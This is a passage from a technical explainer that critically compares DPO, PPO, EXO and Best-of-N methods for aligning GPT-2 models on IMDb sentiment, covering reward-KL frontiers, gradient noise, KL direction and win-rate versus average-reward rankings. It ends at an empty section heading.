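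PPO also needed a learned reward model. The team initialized it from GPT-2-large, trained it on the pairs for three epochs and kept the checkpoint that predicted held-out preferences most accurately.

### Six methods and 22 runs

The comparison covers DPO, three versions of PPO and two simpler baselines:

| Method | What it learns from | What varied between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | β: 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
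| PPO | Learned reward model | Target KL: 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| PPO-GT, the team's version | Classifier score | Target KL: 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| PPO-GT, off the shelf | Classifier score | Target KL: 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Unlikelihood | Preference pairs | α: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred continuations | Preferred texts only | Random seed |

The paper reports a total of 22 runs without a breakdown. Five methods with four settings each make 20, which would leave two seeds for the last baseline. If so, each DPO and PPO setting ran only once.

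Even a model fine-tuned to imitate the preferred continuations perfectly would only write like the winner of a random pair. If half of the reference model's continuations are positive, the winner is positive unless both candidates are negative, so 75% of the reviews would be positive. The divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.19 nats (ln 2 − 1/2). This baseline has no setting that trades more divergence for more reward, so its runs differ only in their random seed.

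Unlikelihood training raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of dispreferred ones, with α weighting the second part. It lacks DPO's reference model and the factor that shrinks DPO's updates once the model ranks a pair correctly. The model can therefore always lower its loss by making a dispreferred text even less likely.

Of the two versions of PPO-GT, the off-the-shelf one used existing settings. For their own version, Rafailov and colleagues normalized the rewards, tuned further settings and used batches of 1,024 continuations per PPO step. They made the same changes to PPO with the learned reward. The software used for the off-the-shelf version is not entirely clear, because the main text cites trlX while the appendix describes a "TRL" run with the settings of the TRL library.

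Each PPO run has a target divergence from the reference model, while in DPO, β determines how far the policy must move from that model to represent a given preference. For the implicit rewards of two continuations to differ by 3, their log-ratios between the policy and the reference model must differ by 3/β, which is 0.6 at β = 5 and 60 at β = 0.05. The four DPO runs therefore range from policies that stay close to the reference model to policies that can move very far from it.

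Every 100 training steps until convergence, the team had each policy continue a set of test prefixes and measured its average reward and its KL divergence, summed over the whole continuation. The plot therefore includes half-trained policies, and a single run can supply points at many different divergences. PPO could have points below 3 nats even though no PPO run had a target that low. In their 2026 rerun of the DPO part, Han and colleagues plotted only the final checkpoint of each run.

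If a training step for PPO means one batch, the team's PPO-GT had received 102,400 classifier scores by its first evaluation, more than the 100,000 used to build the whole DPO data set. PPO-GT also trained on the actual score of each text, while DPO trained only on which of two texts scored higher. PPO-GT is therefore unlikely to have done worse because it had too little information about the reward.

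### DPO's frontier and the claims about it

On the plot, DPO's frontier lies above all the others. Rafailov and colleagues call it "by far the most efficient frontier" and write that DPO's tradeoff "strictly dominates PPO". They find it notable that DPO did better than PPO although both optimize the same objective, and that it did better even when PPO had access to the true reward.

According to the plot's caption, DPO achieves the highest expected reward "for all KL values", a sign of "the quality of the optimization". The experiment is well suited to this claim, which concerns how well each method solves a shared problem. In an earlier version of their abstract, Rafailov and colleagues claimed that fine-tuning with DPO "exceeds RLHF's ability to control sentiment of generations". In the later version, they claimed only that DPO exceeds "PPO-based RLHF". The narrower wording is better because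 RLHF could use a different reinforcement learning algorithm, or the same one with better settings.

### What a lead over PPO-GT can show

No method can exceed the optimal frontier, and PPO-GT is trained directly to reach it. If a DPO policy has more reward at the same divergence, PPO-GT has not reached the best policy for its own objective. This conclusion follows from the mathematics, and the team did not measure it separately.

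The argument holds even if no real network can represent the optimal policy. A DPO policy is one setting of the weights of GPT-2-large, and PPO-GT adjusts the same weights from the same starting point. PPO-GT could therefore have produced the better DPO policy, and a perfect optimizer would have found that policy or one at least as good.

The vertical distance between the two curves has an exact meaning. For two policies with the same divergence from the reference model, the formula for J gives

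reward of DPO − reward of PPO-GT = β · [ KL(π_PPO-GT ‖ π*) − KL(π_DPO ‖ π*) ]

where π* is the optimal policy at price β. If DPO led by 0.1 at a price of 0.05, for example, PPO-GT's policy would be 2 nats farther from π* than DPO's. The plot can only show this difference. Both policies might be far from the optimum, with DPO merely less far, and PPO-GT's own shortfall is at least as large as the gap between the curves.

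A policy that keeps only the most positive 1 in 20 of the reference model's continuations of each prefix, in their original proportions, has a divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which is the lowest of the PPO targets. After an opening of two to eight tokens, a review can usually still go either way, so nearly all of these continuations should be clearly positive. If the reward is the classifier's probability, the highest achievable reward at 3 nats must already be close to 1. At 12 nats, the highest target, a policy could keep only the most positive 1 in 163,000. A trained policy that diverges by 6 or 9 nats and still writes some negative reviews therefore earns less reward than its divergence allows, whichever method produced it. With log-odds as the reward, the highest achievable reward would keep rising with divergence, because a text can always become more emphatically positive.

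The comparison with PPO-GT also narrows down the source of DPO's advantage. PPO-GT has no learned reward model, so errors in such a model can't explain its shortfall, which must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm, its settings or the length of training. The plot is therefore evidence against PPO as the team ran it, but it does not show that a separate reward model does harm.

The PPO-GT runs may have been too short. In the 2019 mock sentiment task, PPO was still below the ceiling after two million continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. With batches of 1,024, two million continuations take about 1,950 PPO steps. Rafailov and colleagues trained "until convergence", but they don't give the number of steps or say how they judged convergence. The 2019 result came from a smaller model that continued novels, so we can't infer from it how many steps GPT-2-large would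 have needed on film reviews.

Hugging Face's tutorial shows that a PPO run can look successful early in training. The tutorial's run trains on about 20,000 continuations in 79 batches, roughly 1% of the number used in 2019, and takes two hours on one graphics processor. In a sample of 16 prefixes, the average score rose from 0.16 to 1.69. However, according to a note in the tutorial, the run has probably not settled at its target of 6 nats and would need longer training or a higher initial penalty. If one step is one batch, Rafailov and colleagues must have trained for longer, because their first evaluation came after 100 steps. But settings that work for a short run with the smallest GPT-2 may work less well for a model six times its size.

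The result of comparing DPO with PPO can depend on PPO's settings. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why PPO does poorly on academic benchmarks and found that a well-tuned version surpassed DPO on other tasks. The 2023 team tuned its own PPO-GT, so its baseline was not deliberately weak, but the DPO paper describes only the batch size and reward normalization used in that tuning.

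DPO's practical result still holds. With a fixed set of pairs, no sampling during training and very little tuning, DPO got closer to the shared optimum than a more complicated method that the team had spent extra effort on. Someone with a similar budget would have good reason to prefer it. But the result doesn't show that DPO has a better objective, or that PPO could never reach the same frontier.

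### The team's explanation: noisy gradients

In their theoretical section, Rafailov and colleagues offer an explanation for PPO's difficulties. PPO estimates from samples how to change the policy, and they argue that these estimates can be very noisy unless one subtracts the right number from the reward.

In its simplest form, the estimate from one sampled continuation is

g = ( R(x,y) − b(x) ) · ∇ log π(y|x)

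where R is the reward minus the KL penalty and b(x) is a baseline, a number that depends only on the prefix. The choice of baseline does not affect the average of g. The probabilities of all continuations always add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own samples is zero, and b(x) multiplies that zero. The baseline does affect how much g varies from sample to sample.

Suppose a policy has just started training, so the KL penalty is zero. It writes a positive review half the time, and its only adjustable weight sets the log-odds of doing so. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight is then 0.5 for a positive review and −0.5 for a negative one.

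| Rewards (positive, negative) | Baseline | g after a positive review | g after a negative review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11, 10 | 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 11, 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which policy is best, but without a baseline it multiplies the standard deviation of the individual estimates by 21. Half of the samples then point in the wrong direction. Averaging over a batch of 1,024 reduces the standard error to about 0.16, which is still large relative to the true value of 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, any single sample gives exactly 0.25.

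Rafailov and colleagues derive the baseline β log Z(x), the same term that cancels out of the DPO loss. By the formula for the optimal policy π*, the reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z(x) for every continuation that π* can produce. Once the policy is optimal, subtracting this baseline leaves zero for every sample, so the gradient estimates have no noise and the policy does not change. With any other baseline, the samples would keep changing an already optimal policy.

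PPO uses a value function in place of the normalizing term, but Rafailov and colleagues note that this function can be difficult to train. Earlier work sometimes subtracted the reward of a human-written text instead, in effect estimating the term from a single sample. DPO needs no baseline because it compares two continuations of the same prefix.

The mathematics is sound, and it supports the view that PPO-GT's problem was optimization. The team points out that the missing term "does not affect the optimal solution". It is harder to judge whether noise caused the gap on the IMDb plot. The PPO runs had a value function, and the team's own versions also had normalized rewards and large batches, all of which should reduce the noise, yet DPO still performed better. Some noise may have remained, but the learning rate, the clipping or an early stop could also have caused the gap. The paper reports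 no measurements of gradient variance and no PPO runs that differ only in their baseline, so the noise explanation is plausible but untested.

Normalizing the rewards would not by itself have lowered PPO-GT's frontier. Subtracting a constant from the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and dividing them by a constant only moves the policy along the same frontier, as changing β would. If the code recalculates the two constants for each batch, however, the objective shifts slightly during training.

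### Error bars, readers and model size

The plot has no error bars, and the 22 runs leave almost no room for repeats. The 2019 and 2022 experiments used five random seeds per setting. A lead the team calls "by far" the largest is unlikely to be an accident, but the plot can't show whether all of DPO's curve would stay above PPO-GT's in a second set of runs.

Taking the best checkpoints also makes a curve look slightly too high. If ten checkpoints have the same true reward and each is measured with random error, the highest measurement will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true reward. This raises the curve more for a method with more checkpoints in some part of the plot. The effect shrinks as the number of test prefixes grows, but the paper doesn't give that number.

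An estimate of the highest achievable reward would have helped more than error bars, because it would have shown how close DPO came to the optimum. At a KL divergence near 3 nats, the team could have made this estimate using the reweighting method from 2019 with a modest amount of computation. Sampling a thousand continuations for each of 500 prefixes produces 500,000 texts, fewer than PPO generates in 500 steps at this batch size.

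The DPO paper's human study covers only summaries, so no one judged whether the winning reviews were good. Text can have a high classifier score and a moderate KL divergence and still be something no reader would want. In an example from *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), a PPO-trained model calls a film fantastic and then repeats the same two sentences of praise, ending in "everything was top-notch", until the text stops. The KL penalty is poor at preventing this. Once a sentence has appeared several times, a language model like GPT-2 tends to give it a high probability, so each further repetition adds little to the divergence. The example comes from a different experiment and doesn't show that the DPO paper's policies had the same fault, but samples from each frontier beside the plot would have helped readers check.

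All the sentiment runs used GPT-2-large. The paper's largest models have about 6 billion parameters, but the team used them only for tasks without a known reward. The experiment therefore can't show whether PPO-GT would catch up or fall further behind with a larger model.

### Later runs and public copies of the data

Several groups have since trained DPO on film reviews, but the comparison with PPO-GT has no clear independent replication. The closest is *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), which also uses GPT-2-large and plots reward against KL divergence for both PPO and DPO. Its PPO learns from a reward model fitted to preferences, so it corresponds to the 2023 paper's ordinary PPO, not PPO-GT. The researchers also trained their own classifier and used its log-odds as the reward, so the maximum reward on the plot is different. The main discussion ranks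 the paper's new method first but does not rank PPO against DPO.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) also trained models with PPO and DPO on the task. Both methods increased the reward, but the paper's modified version of DPO did better than either. The paper reports reward and GPT-2 perplexity instead of a reward-KL frontier, so these results can't show which method gained more reward at the same divergence.

Other reruns cover only the DPO side. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the frontier from its own implementation of DPO as efficient, though the paper's two new variants did better. This is some independent evidence that DPO works well on the task, but the experiment did not include PPO. Han and colleagues kept GPT-2-large and the siebert classifier, which makes their setup one of the closest to the original. But they trained on only 175 comparisons, one pair per prefix, because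 they were studying which pairs are worth labeling. Their learning rate was also ten times the 2023 default, so their curves should not be expected to match the original ones, even for the same β.

The public preference data also differ from the original. Hugging Face hosts two datasets by a user called insub, each with about 50,000 rows, a third of the original number of pairs. The datasets' names refer to GPT-2-large and the siebert classifier, and include prefix lengths of 3 and 20 tokens, whereas the original prefixes varied from 2 to 8 tokens.

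Users have reported problems with both sets on Hugging Face. One found that the prefixes in the 20-token set were "not strictly 20" tokens long. Another found that the classifier gave similar scores to the preferred and dispreferred texts in the other set. These labels may still be correct, since under the 2023 rule one review is preferred even when both are almost equally positive. But similar scores make the labels sensitive to small changes in the text, such as a different way of joining the prefix to its continuation before scoring. For a faithful rerun, it would be safer to generate the four continuations per prefix again and publish their scores with the pairs.

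## EXO: testing whether DPO optimizes its stated objective

Rafailov and colleagues assumed that DPO and PPO optimize the same objective and differ only in how well they do it. Haozhe Ji and colleagues dispute this in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. They accept that the two methods share an ideal policy, π*. But if the network can't represent π* exactly, each method can only approximate it, and they argue that DPO finds the wrong approximation. Their loss, efficient exact optimization (EXO), is meant to find the approximation that best satisfies the RLHF objective. They tested it against DPO and PPO on film reviews.

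### Two directions of one divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over the policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy often generates text that is very unlikely under π*. The forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the outputs of π*, so it is large when the policy almost never generates text that is common under π*.

The RLHF objective equals a constant minus β times the reverse KL, as the derivation of π* showed. To find the counterpart for DPO, Ji and colleagues extended its loss from two continuations to K. They sample K continuations of a prefix from the reference model, then turn the rewards and the policy's probabilities into two sets of shares, each adding up to one:

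p_r(i) ∝ exp( r(x,y_i)/β_r )

p_π(i) ∝ ( π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) )^β_π

The generalized DPO loss is −Σ_i p_r(i) log p_π(i), which equals KL(p_r ‖ p_π) up to a constant. It reduces to the ordinary DPO loss when there are two continuations, with reward shares of 1 for the preferred and 0 for the dispreferred. Ji and colleagues prove that, with β_π = 1, the gradient of the generalized loss approaches that of the forward KL from π* to the policy as K grows without limit.

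A small example shows why the direction could matter. Suppose that π* praises a film's jokes in 49% of its reviews and its sad ending in another 49%. The remaining 2% are muddled reviews that attempt both and score badly. Suppose also that the network is too crude to keep the two kinds of praise apart, so it can only specialize in jokes or blend everything:

| Policy | Jokes | Muddled | Sad ending | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
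|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.64 |
| Blend | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The blend has the lower forward KL, even though half of its reviews are muddled. The specialist has the lower reverse KL and scores 0.63β higher on the RLHF objective, but it hardly ever mentions a sad ending. Researchers call the forward KL mean-seeking because the fitted policy lands between the peaks, and the reverse KL mode-seeking because the policy concentrates on one peak.

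A real language model is far less crude than this and can easily learn to write two kinds of review. Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models which write one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the form of π*, because the classifier scores a finished review, while the model must choose each word before the rest exists. But the proof doesn't establish how closely GPT-2-large can approximate π* on film reviews. If it can come close, the two directions lead to nearly the same policy.

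### The EXO loss

EXO uses the same shares but puts the policy first:

L_EXO = Σ_i p_π(i) log ( p_π(i) / p_r(i) )

Substituting the definition of p_r gives

β_r · L_EXO = −Σ_i p_π(i) r(x,y_i) + β_r Σ_i p_π(i) log p_π(i) + constant

This is the RLHF objective applied to a list of K texts, with its sign reversed. It balances the average reward on the list against a penalty for moving away from equal shares. Ji and colleagues prove that when K is infinite, the gradient of this objective equals that of the reverse KL. All K texts come from the reference model, so EXO needs no new samples during training.

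For preference pairs without scores, EXO needs one adjustment. A label that gives the dispreferred text a share of exactly zero would make the loss infinite, so Ji and colleagues use 1 − ε and ε in place of 1 and 0, with ε = 0.001. Let m be the margin by which the policy's implicit reward favors the preferred text, and s = σ(m). The pair loss is then

s · log ( s/(1−ε) ) + (1−s) · log ( (1−s)/ε )

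DPO's loss for the same pair is −log s. Differentiating both with respect to m shows how strongly each one pushes the margin up:

| Current margin m | Push from DPO | Push from EXO |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0 |

EXO's gradient is close to zero on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, where DPO's gradient is largest, and it is concentrated on pairs where the policy has no strong preference. This is mode-seeking behavior within a single pair. EXO also stops increasing the margin at 6.9, where s reaches 0.999, while DPO keeps increasing it, though weakly.

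### The film-review experiment

The team again initialized the policy and reward models from GPT-2-large, and used the log-odds of their own IMDb classifier as the ground-truth reward. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 throughout.

The experiments compared the methods in two settings. In the first, DPO and EXO learned directly from preference pairs. In the second, DPO, EXO and PPO all used a reward model fitted to the preferences, with K = 4 or K = 8 scored continuations per prefix for DPO and EXO. DPO and EXO used all the same training settings, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 64 and one pass over the data. For PPO, the team searched over learning rates, batch size, training length and other settings in 15 trials and reported the best result.

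Each point on the plot is a checkpoint, which the team evaluated on 512 test prefixes with four continuations of up to 512 tokens each. EXO had the highest frontier in both settings. Ji and colleagues describe its lead over DPO as large when the methods learned from pairs, but they show only the curves and give no numerical values. With the reward model, EXO's frontier rose with K and began to level off. DPO's frontier was higher with four scored continuations than with pairs, but fell again with eight.

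That fall is the best evidence for the team's explanation. More scored continuations should make training easier, and they did for EXO. For DPO, they also bring the loss closer to the forward KL, so one would expect a decline if the forward KL is the wrong target. The rise between pairs and four continuations is harder to interpret because the training signal also changed from labels to a reward model's scores.

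A separate plot of reward against training steps shows EXO reaching high, stable rewards in fewer steps than DPO or PPO. The bands around the curves show the standard deviation among four continuations of the same prefix, averaged over the 512 prefixes. They therefore measure how varied the outputs are, not how much results would differ between training runs.

Ji and colleagues also looked directly for mean-seeking. They sampled 256 continuations of "This Fox spectacle was a big hit when released in" from the reference model and compared the weights that π* and the trained policies give them. EXO's weights closely followed those of π* on texts that are likely under the reference model, while DPO gave too much weight to unlikely ones. The appendix shows a similar pattern for other prefixes.

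This matches the prediction, but 256 samples are limited evidence. If π* in these plots used the training value of β = 0.1, a text that scored 0.5 higher in log-odds than another got 148 times the weight, so a few texts may have determined the curve. The plots also leave out texts that the trained policies write but the reference model would rarely produce.

### What else differed between the runs

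In DPO and EXO, the effective penalty on divergence is the product of β_r and β_π. With the reward model, both methods used 0.1 for each, giving a penalty of 0.01 per nat. PPO used its library's default β of 0.1, which the team does not list among the settings it tuned. Because PPO's penalty was ten times as large, one would expect it to settle at a lower reward even with perfect optimization. This weakens the comparison of training speed but matters less for the frontier plot, which compares rewards at equal divergence.

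The frontier plot has a different limitation. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO at four values of β, whereas DPO learned from pairs here at β_π = 0.1 only. Its frontier is the path of one setting through training, and another value might have given a better one. Using identical settings for DPO and EXO is fair in one sense, but it doesn't establish that the settings suit both losses equally well. At a margin of zero, for example, EXO's push is more than three times DPO's. (The Adam optimizer, which both used, cancels much of a constant difference in scale, but the ratio changes with the margin.)

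The pair version of EXO is also not exact in the sense of the theorem. Suppose that two continuations differ in reward by 1 and the labels follow Bradley–Terry, so the better one wins 73% of the time. Given unlimited labels and a perfect network, DPO settles at a margin of 1, which is correct. EXO's smoothed labels lead to

m = (2 · 0.73 − 1) · ln(0.999/0.001) = 3.2

If the higher-scoring text always wins, EXO's target margin is 6.9 whether the two reviews score nearly the same or one is strongly positive and the other strongly negative. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) raises a related objection to a later generalization of EXO, arguing that reducing it to pairs changes what counts as optimal. So EXO's large lead over DPO on pairs cannot come simply from optimizing the RLHF objective more exactly. The way it weights pairs during training may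 just work better with this data.

The reward-model version has a firmer basis, but the theorem assumes unlimited K. Eight samples can represent a target at most ln 8, or 2.1 nats, from the reference model. This version also matches the original RLHF objective only when β_π = 1. When β_π = 0.1, the theorem applies instead to a mixture of the policy and the reference model. In a dialogue experiment, Ji and colleagues varied β_π while holding the product of the two settings at 0.05. GPT-4 preferred EXO's output to the reference model's 83.5% of the time at β_π = 0.5 and 76.5% at β_π = 1. With only 100 prompts, the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that matching the objective exactly improves the result.

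PPO complicates the theory because it optimizes the reverse KL, as EXO does, but still had a lower frontier. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of reinforcement learning, which is plausible and resembles the explanation in the DPO paper. The direction of the KL alone therefore does not determine how a method ranks, and they leave a systematic comparison of variance and bias in PPO, DPO and EXO to future work.

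A more direct test would vary the model size. If DPO does worse than EXO because GPT-2-large can't represent π*, the gap should shrink as the model grows. The film-review experiment used only one size, so it supports the claim that reversing the KL divergence in the loss helps, but it doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason.

### Later tests and a competing account

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) agree that DPO does not optimize the reverse KL, but they argue that it still behaves as a mode-seeking method. DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred texts, and the freed probability goes disproportionately to the texts that are already most likely under the current policy. In their account, offline methods are mode-covering (their term for the behavior associated with the forward KL) when they only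 raise the probability of good texts.

Ji and colleagues analyze a loss with unlimited scored samples, while Tajwar and colleagues analyze single updates on suitably chosen pairs. Neither result covers DPO on a finite set of film-review pairs.

Tajwar and colleagues also observed that when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO on instruction data, the probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred responses fell. The freed probability went to responses outside the data, which may be good or bad. This shift could produce a misplaced distribution even if the forward KL played no part.

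*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the KL's direction. Its family of losses has a setting α that moves the loss gradually from EXO, near α = 0, to DPO, near α = 1. (The paper defines the order of the two distributions differently, so it calls DPO's divergence the reverse KL.) All the pair losses in the family use smoothed labels, which removes one difference between EXO and DPO.

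They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue preferences and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the starting model. The win rate changed smoothly with α and peaked at 0.1, close to the EXO end. The best setting beat the DPO end by more than 20%. This suggests that the direction matters in itself, at least for that model and data. The paper's main table is weaker evidence because its figures for DPO, EXO and PPO come from Ji and colleagues, not from new runs.

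With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, however, Han, Jiang and colleagues used values of α between 0.925 and 0.99, almost at the DPO end. We would expect this for larger networks if the capacity explanation is right. But they also changed the data and replaced the ratio to the reference model with a length-normalized probability, so model size is only one possible cause.

Neither they nor Tajwar and colleagues returned to film reviews. The original project's Hugging Face model collection, *Efficient Exact Optimization*, includes a reward model from the IMDb experiment, which would make a rerun easier. The most useful rerun would give DPO and EXO the same smoothed labels, train both at several values of β_π and repeat each run with different seeds.

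## Best-of-N: ranking methods by average reward or by win rate

DPO, PPO and EXO all change the model's weights, so a low frontier may only mean that training went badly. Best-of-N draws N continuations of a prefix from the unchanged reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Because it needs no training and has only one setting, N, it is a good standard for judging the trained methods. One such comparison showed that the ranking of DPO and PPO on film reviews can depend on whether researchers report average reward or win rate.

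### Cost and distance from the reference model

Best-of-N takes a lot of compute at generation time, because every output requires N samples and N reward scores. It can still compete with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, WebGPT, the company's web-browsing question answerer, did better with Best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts let it visit many more websites.

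A short calculation gives the method's KL divergence. Let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that a given text outscores. For the reference model's own outputs, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N samples is a text with a high u, and Best-of-N multiplies the probability of each text by N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning texts. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/N, so

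KL = ln N − (N−1)/N

The average of u over the winners is N/(N+1), which is also the win rate against the reference model.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so Best-of-N is practical only fairly close to the reference model.

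Papers commonly gave the formula as the exact divergence until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence is 0.46 nats at N = 4 and never exceeds 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include the same text twice. If no continuation has a probability above one in a million and no two have the same reward, the error at N = 128 is at most 0.03 nats.

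Best-of-N has close to the highest possible win rate at each divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy that achieves the maximum. This policy has the same form as π*, with u in place of the reward. Best-of-N comes within one percentage point of its win rate for every N. The gap is largest at N = 2, where Best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. The Best-of-N curve is therefore a close estimate of the maximum win rate. The maximum average reward is much harder to estimate, as the 2019 experiment showed.

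### Training a model to imitate it

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, tried to avoid the cost at generation by training a model to write, in one attempt, what Best-of-N would have selected. They first worked out how likely Best-of-N is to return a particular text y. Let F(y) be the probability that an output of the reference model scores below y. Best-of-N returns y if none of the N samples scores higher and at least one of them is y. If no two texts have the same reward, this gives

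π_BoN(y) = ( F(y) + π_ref(y) )^N − F(y)^N

Their method, vBoN, minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the trained policy to this distribution. The objective has a simpler lower bound, and models trained on the bound performed about as well:

L(π) = (N−1) · E[ ln F(y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF objective with ln F as the reward and a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1/(N−1). A larger N lets the policy move further from the reference model. Raising N does not require more samples, because it is only a parameter in the formula.

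The classifier's score affects the objective only through F, which depends on how texts rank, not on how far apart their scores are. Replacing the classifier's probability with its log-odds would change π* but not vBoN's target. The logarithm also makes the objective more sensitive to poor texts than to good ones. Moving a text from the 10th to the 50th percentile of the reference model's outputs raises ln F by 1.61, but moving it from the 90th to the 99th raises it by only 0.10.

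Amini and colleagues estimated F before training, using about 200 samples per prefix. In a statistical test, these estimates differed significantly from 600-sample estimates for only 0.06% of the prefixes. But this test is a weak check on the estimates for the very best texts, which matter most when N is large. At N = 512, a typical winner is in the top 0.2% of outputs, and 200 samples are too few to distinguish the top 0.2% from the top 0.5%.

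Gui and colleagues had their own way to imitate Best-of-N, called BoNBoN. It trains on the best and worst of N samples and combines two losses. One is ordinary fine-tuning on the best sample. The other pushes the difference between the two samples' log-ratios (policy to reference model) toward the exact average it has under Best-of-N:

(N−1) · ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1) )

For N = 8, the target margin is about 18 nats. DPO's loss has no such target and keeps falling as the margin widens. In tests on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN had higher win rates than DPO for a given departure from the reference model. Some DPO runs with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average response length.

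### One set of runs, two rankings

Amini and colleagues compared these methods on film reviews. They used Hugging Face's small GPT-2 tuned on IMDb. The reward was a DistilBERT classifier's estimate of the probability that a review was positive. The training prompts were the first two to eight tokens of 5,000 reviews, and the test set was another 512 prompts. The PPO runs were PPO-GT with the trlx library's default settings.

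For DPO, the paper reports sampling six reviews per prompt and using "the resulting 12 pairwise comparisons". Six reviews form 15 pairs (6 × 5 / 2), and the paper doesn't mention discarding any, so the full training set had either 60,000 or 75,000 pairs. The difference probably has little effect on the ranking, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between 12 and 15 pairs per prompt.

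The comparison included many more runs than the one in the DPO paper. The team trained DPO with 11 values of β and three seeds each, PPO with 16 values and two seeds each, and vBoN and BoNBoN with 11 values of N and three seeds each. They plotted the trained models' win rate over the reference model against KL divergence, and did the same for average reward. They then counted how many of each method's points were on the Pareto front, the set of points that no other point beats on both axes.

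| Method | Share of the win-rate front | Share of the average-reward front |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO thus did much better than PPO on win rate but worse on average reward, as Amini and colleagues also say. The table leaves out Best-of-N itself, which was the most effective method on both plots. On the win-rate plot, the team calculated both of Best-of-N's coordinates from the formulas above instead of measuring them.

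These shares are a crude measure because they don't show how far ahead a method is, and a method can gain points just by having many runs in a part of the plot with few other runs. The percentages are consistent with fronts of as few as 24 and 30 points, in which case PPO would have supplied one point to the first and ten to the second.

The KL estimates on the horizontal axis are also noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the usual estimate from samples can be negative, although a true KL divergence never is. They calculate the divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary at each token of a sampled text. When they used the same idea to train models on the sentiment task, more of the models reached the Pareto front. A method's share of the front can therefore depend on how the code estimates KL.

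Errors in the divergence can't easily explain the reversal, though. Both plots show the same trained models, so switching between average reward and win rate changes each point's height but not its divergence.

### How a policy can win more often and score lower

Suppose the reference model writes negative, good and ecstatic reviews equally often, and the classifier gives them positive-sentiment probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.999. Policy A writes good and ecstatic reviews equally often and no negative ones. Policy B writes mostly ecstatic reviews but still produces some negative ones. Both policies have a KL divergence of about 0.4 nats from the reference model.

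| Policy | Negative | Good | Ecstatic | Average probability | Average log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.65 | 2.05 | 50% |
| A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.95 | 4.55 | 67% |
| B | 13% | 10% | 77% | 0.87 | 5.16 | 71% |

The win rates are against the reference model and count a tie as half a win. B also beats A in 60% of direct comparisons, yet A has the higher average probability. Replacing a negative review with a good one adds 0.85 to the score, while replacing a good review with an ecstatic one adds only 0.10. A win rate doesn't reflect the size of these differences. If the reward is the log-odds instead of the probability, B has the higher average too, although neither policy has changed.

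The reversal requires a reward with more than two levels. If the score were simply 0 or 1, with ties counted as half, the win rate would be

1/2 + (average reward of the policy − average reward of the reference model)/2

and both measures would always rank policies in the same order.

Something similar may have happened with DPO and PPO. PPO trained on the classifier's probability, so it could gain a lot of reward by eliminating negative reviews but almost none by making good reviews better. DPO trained on labels. If the team followed the DPO paper's rule that the higher score always wins, a pair scoring 0.90 and 0.999 got the same kind of label as a pair scoring 0.05 and 0.90. Amini and colleagues suggest that the "contrastive nature of DPO's loss" may explain the result, but they don't report the score distributions that would test this.

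The vBoN runs also used PPO, but with the classifier's score replaced by one that depends on rank. They supplied half of the win-rate front, so reinforcement learning can reach high win rates when it has a suitable reward. They also supplied half of the average-reward front, where ordinary PPO should have had an advantage because it trained on the plotted reward. This suggests that the default PPO runs had not found the best policies for their own objective.

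### Which measure to use

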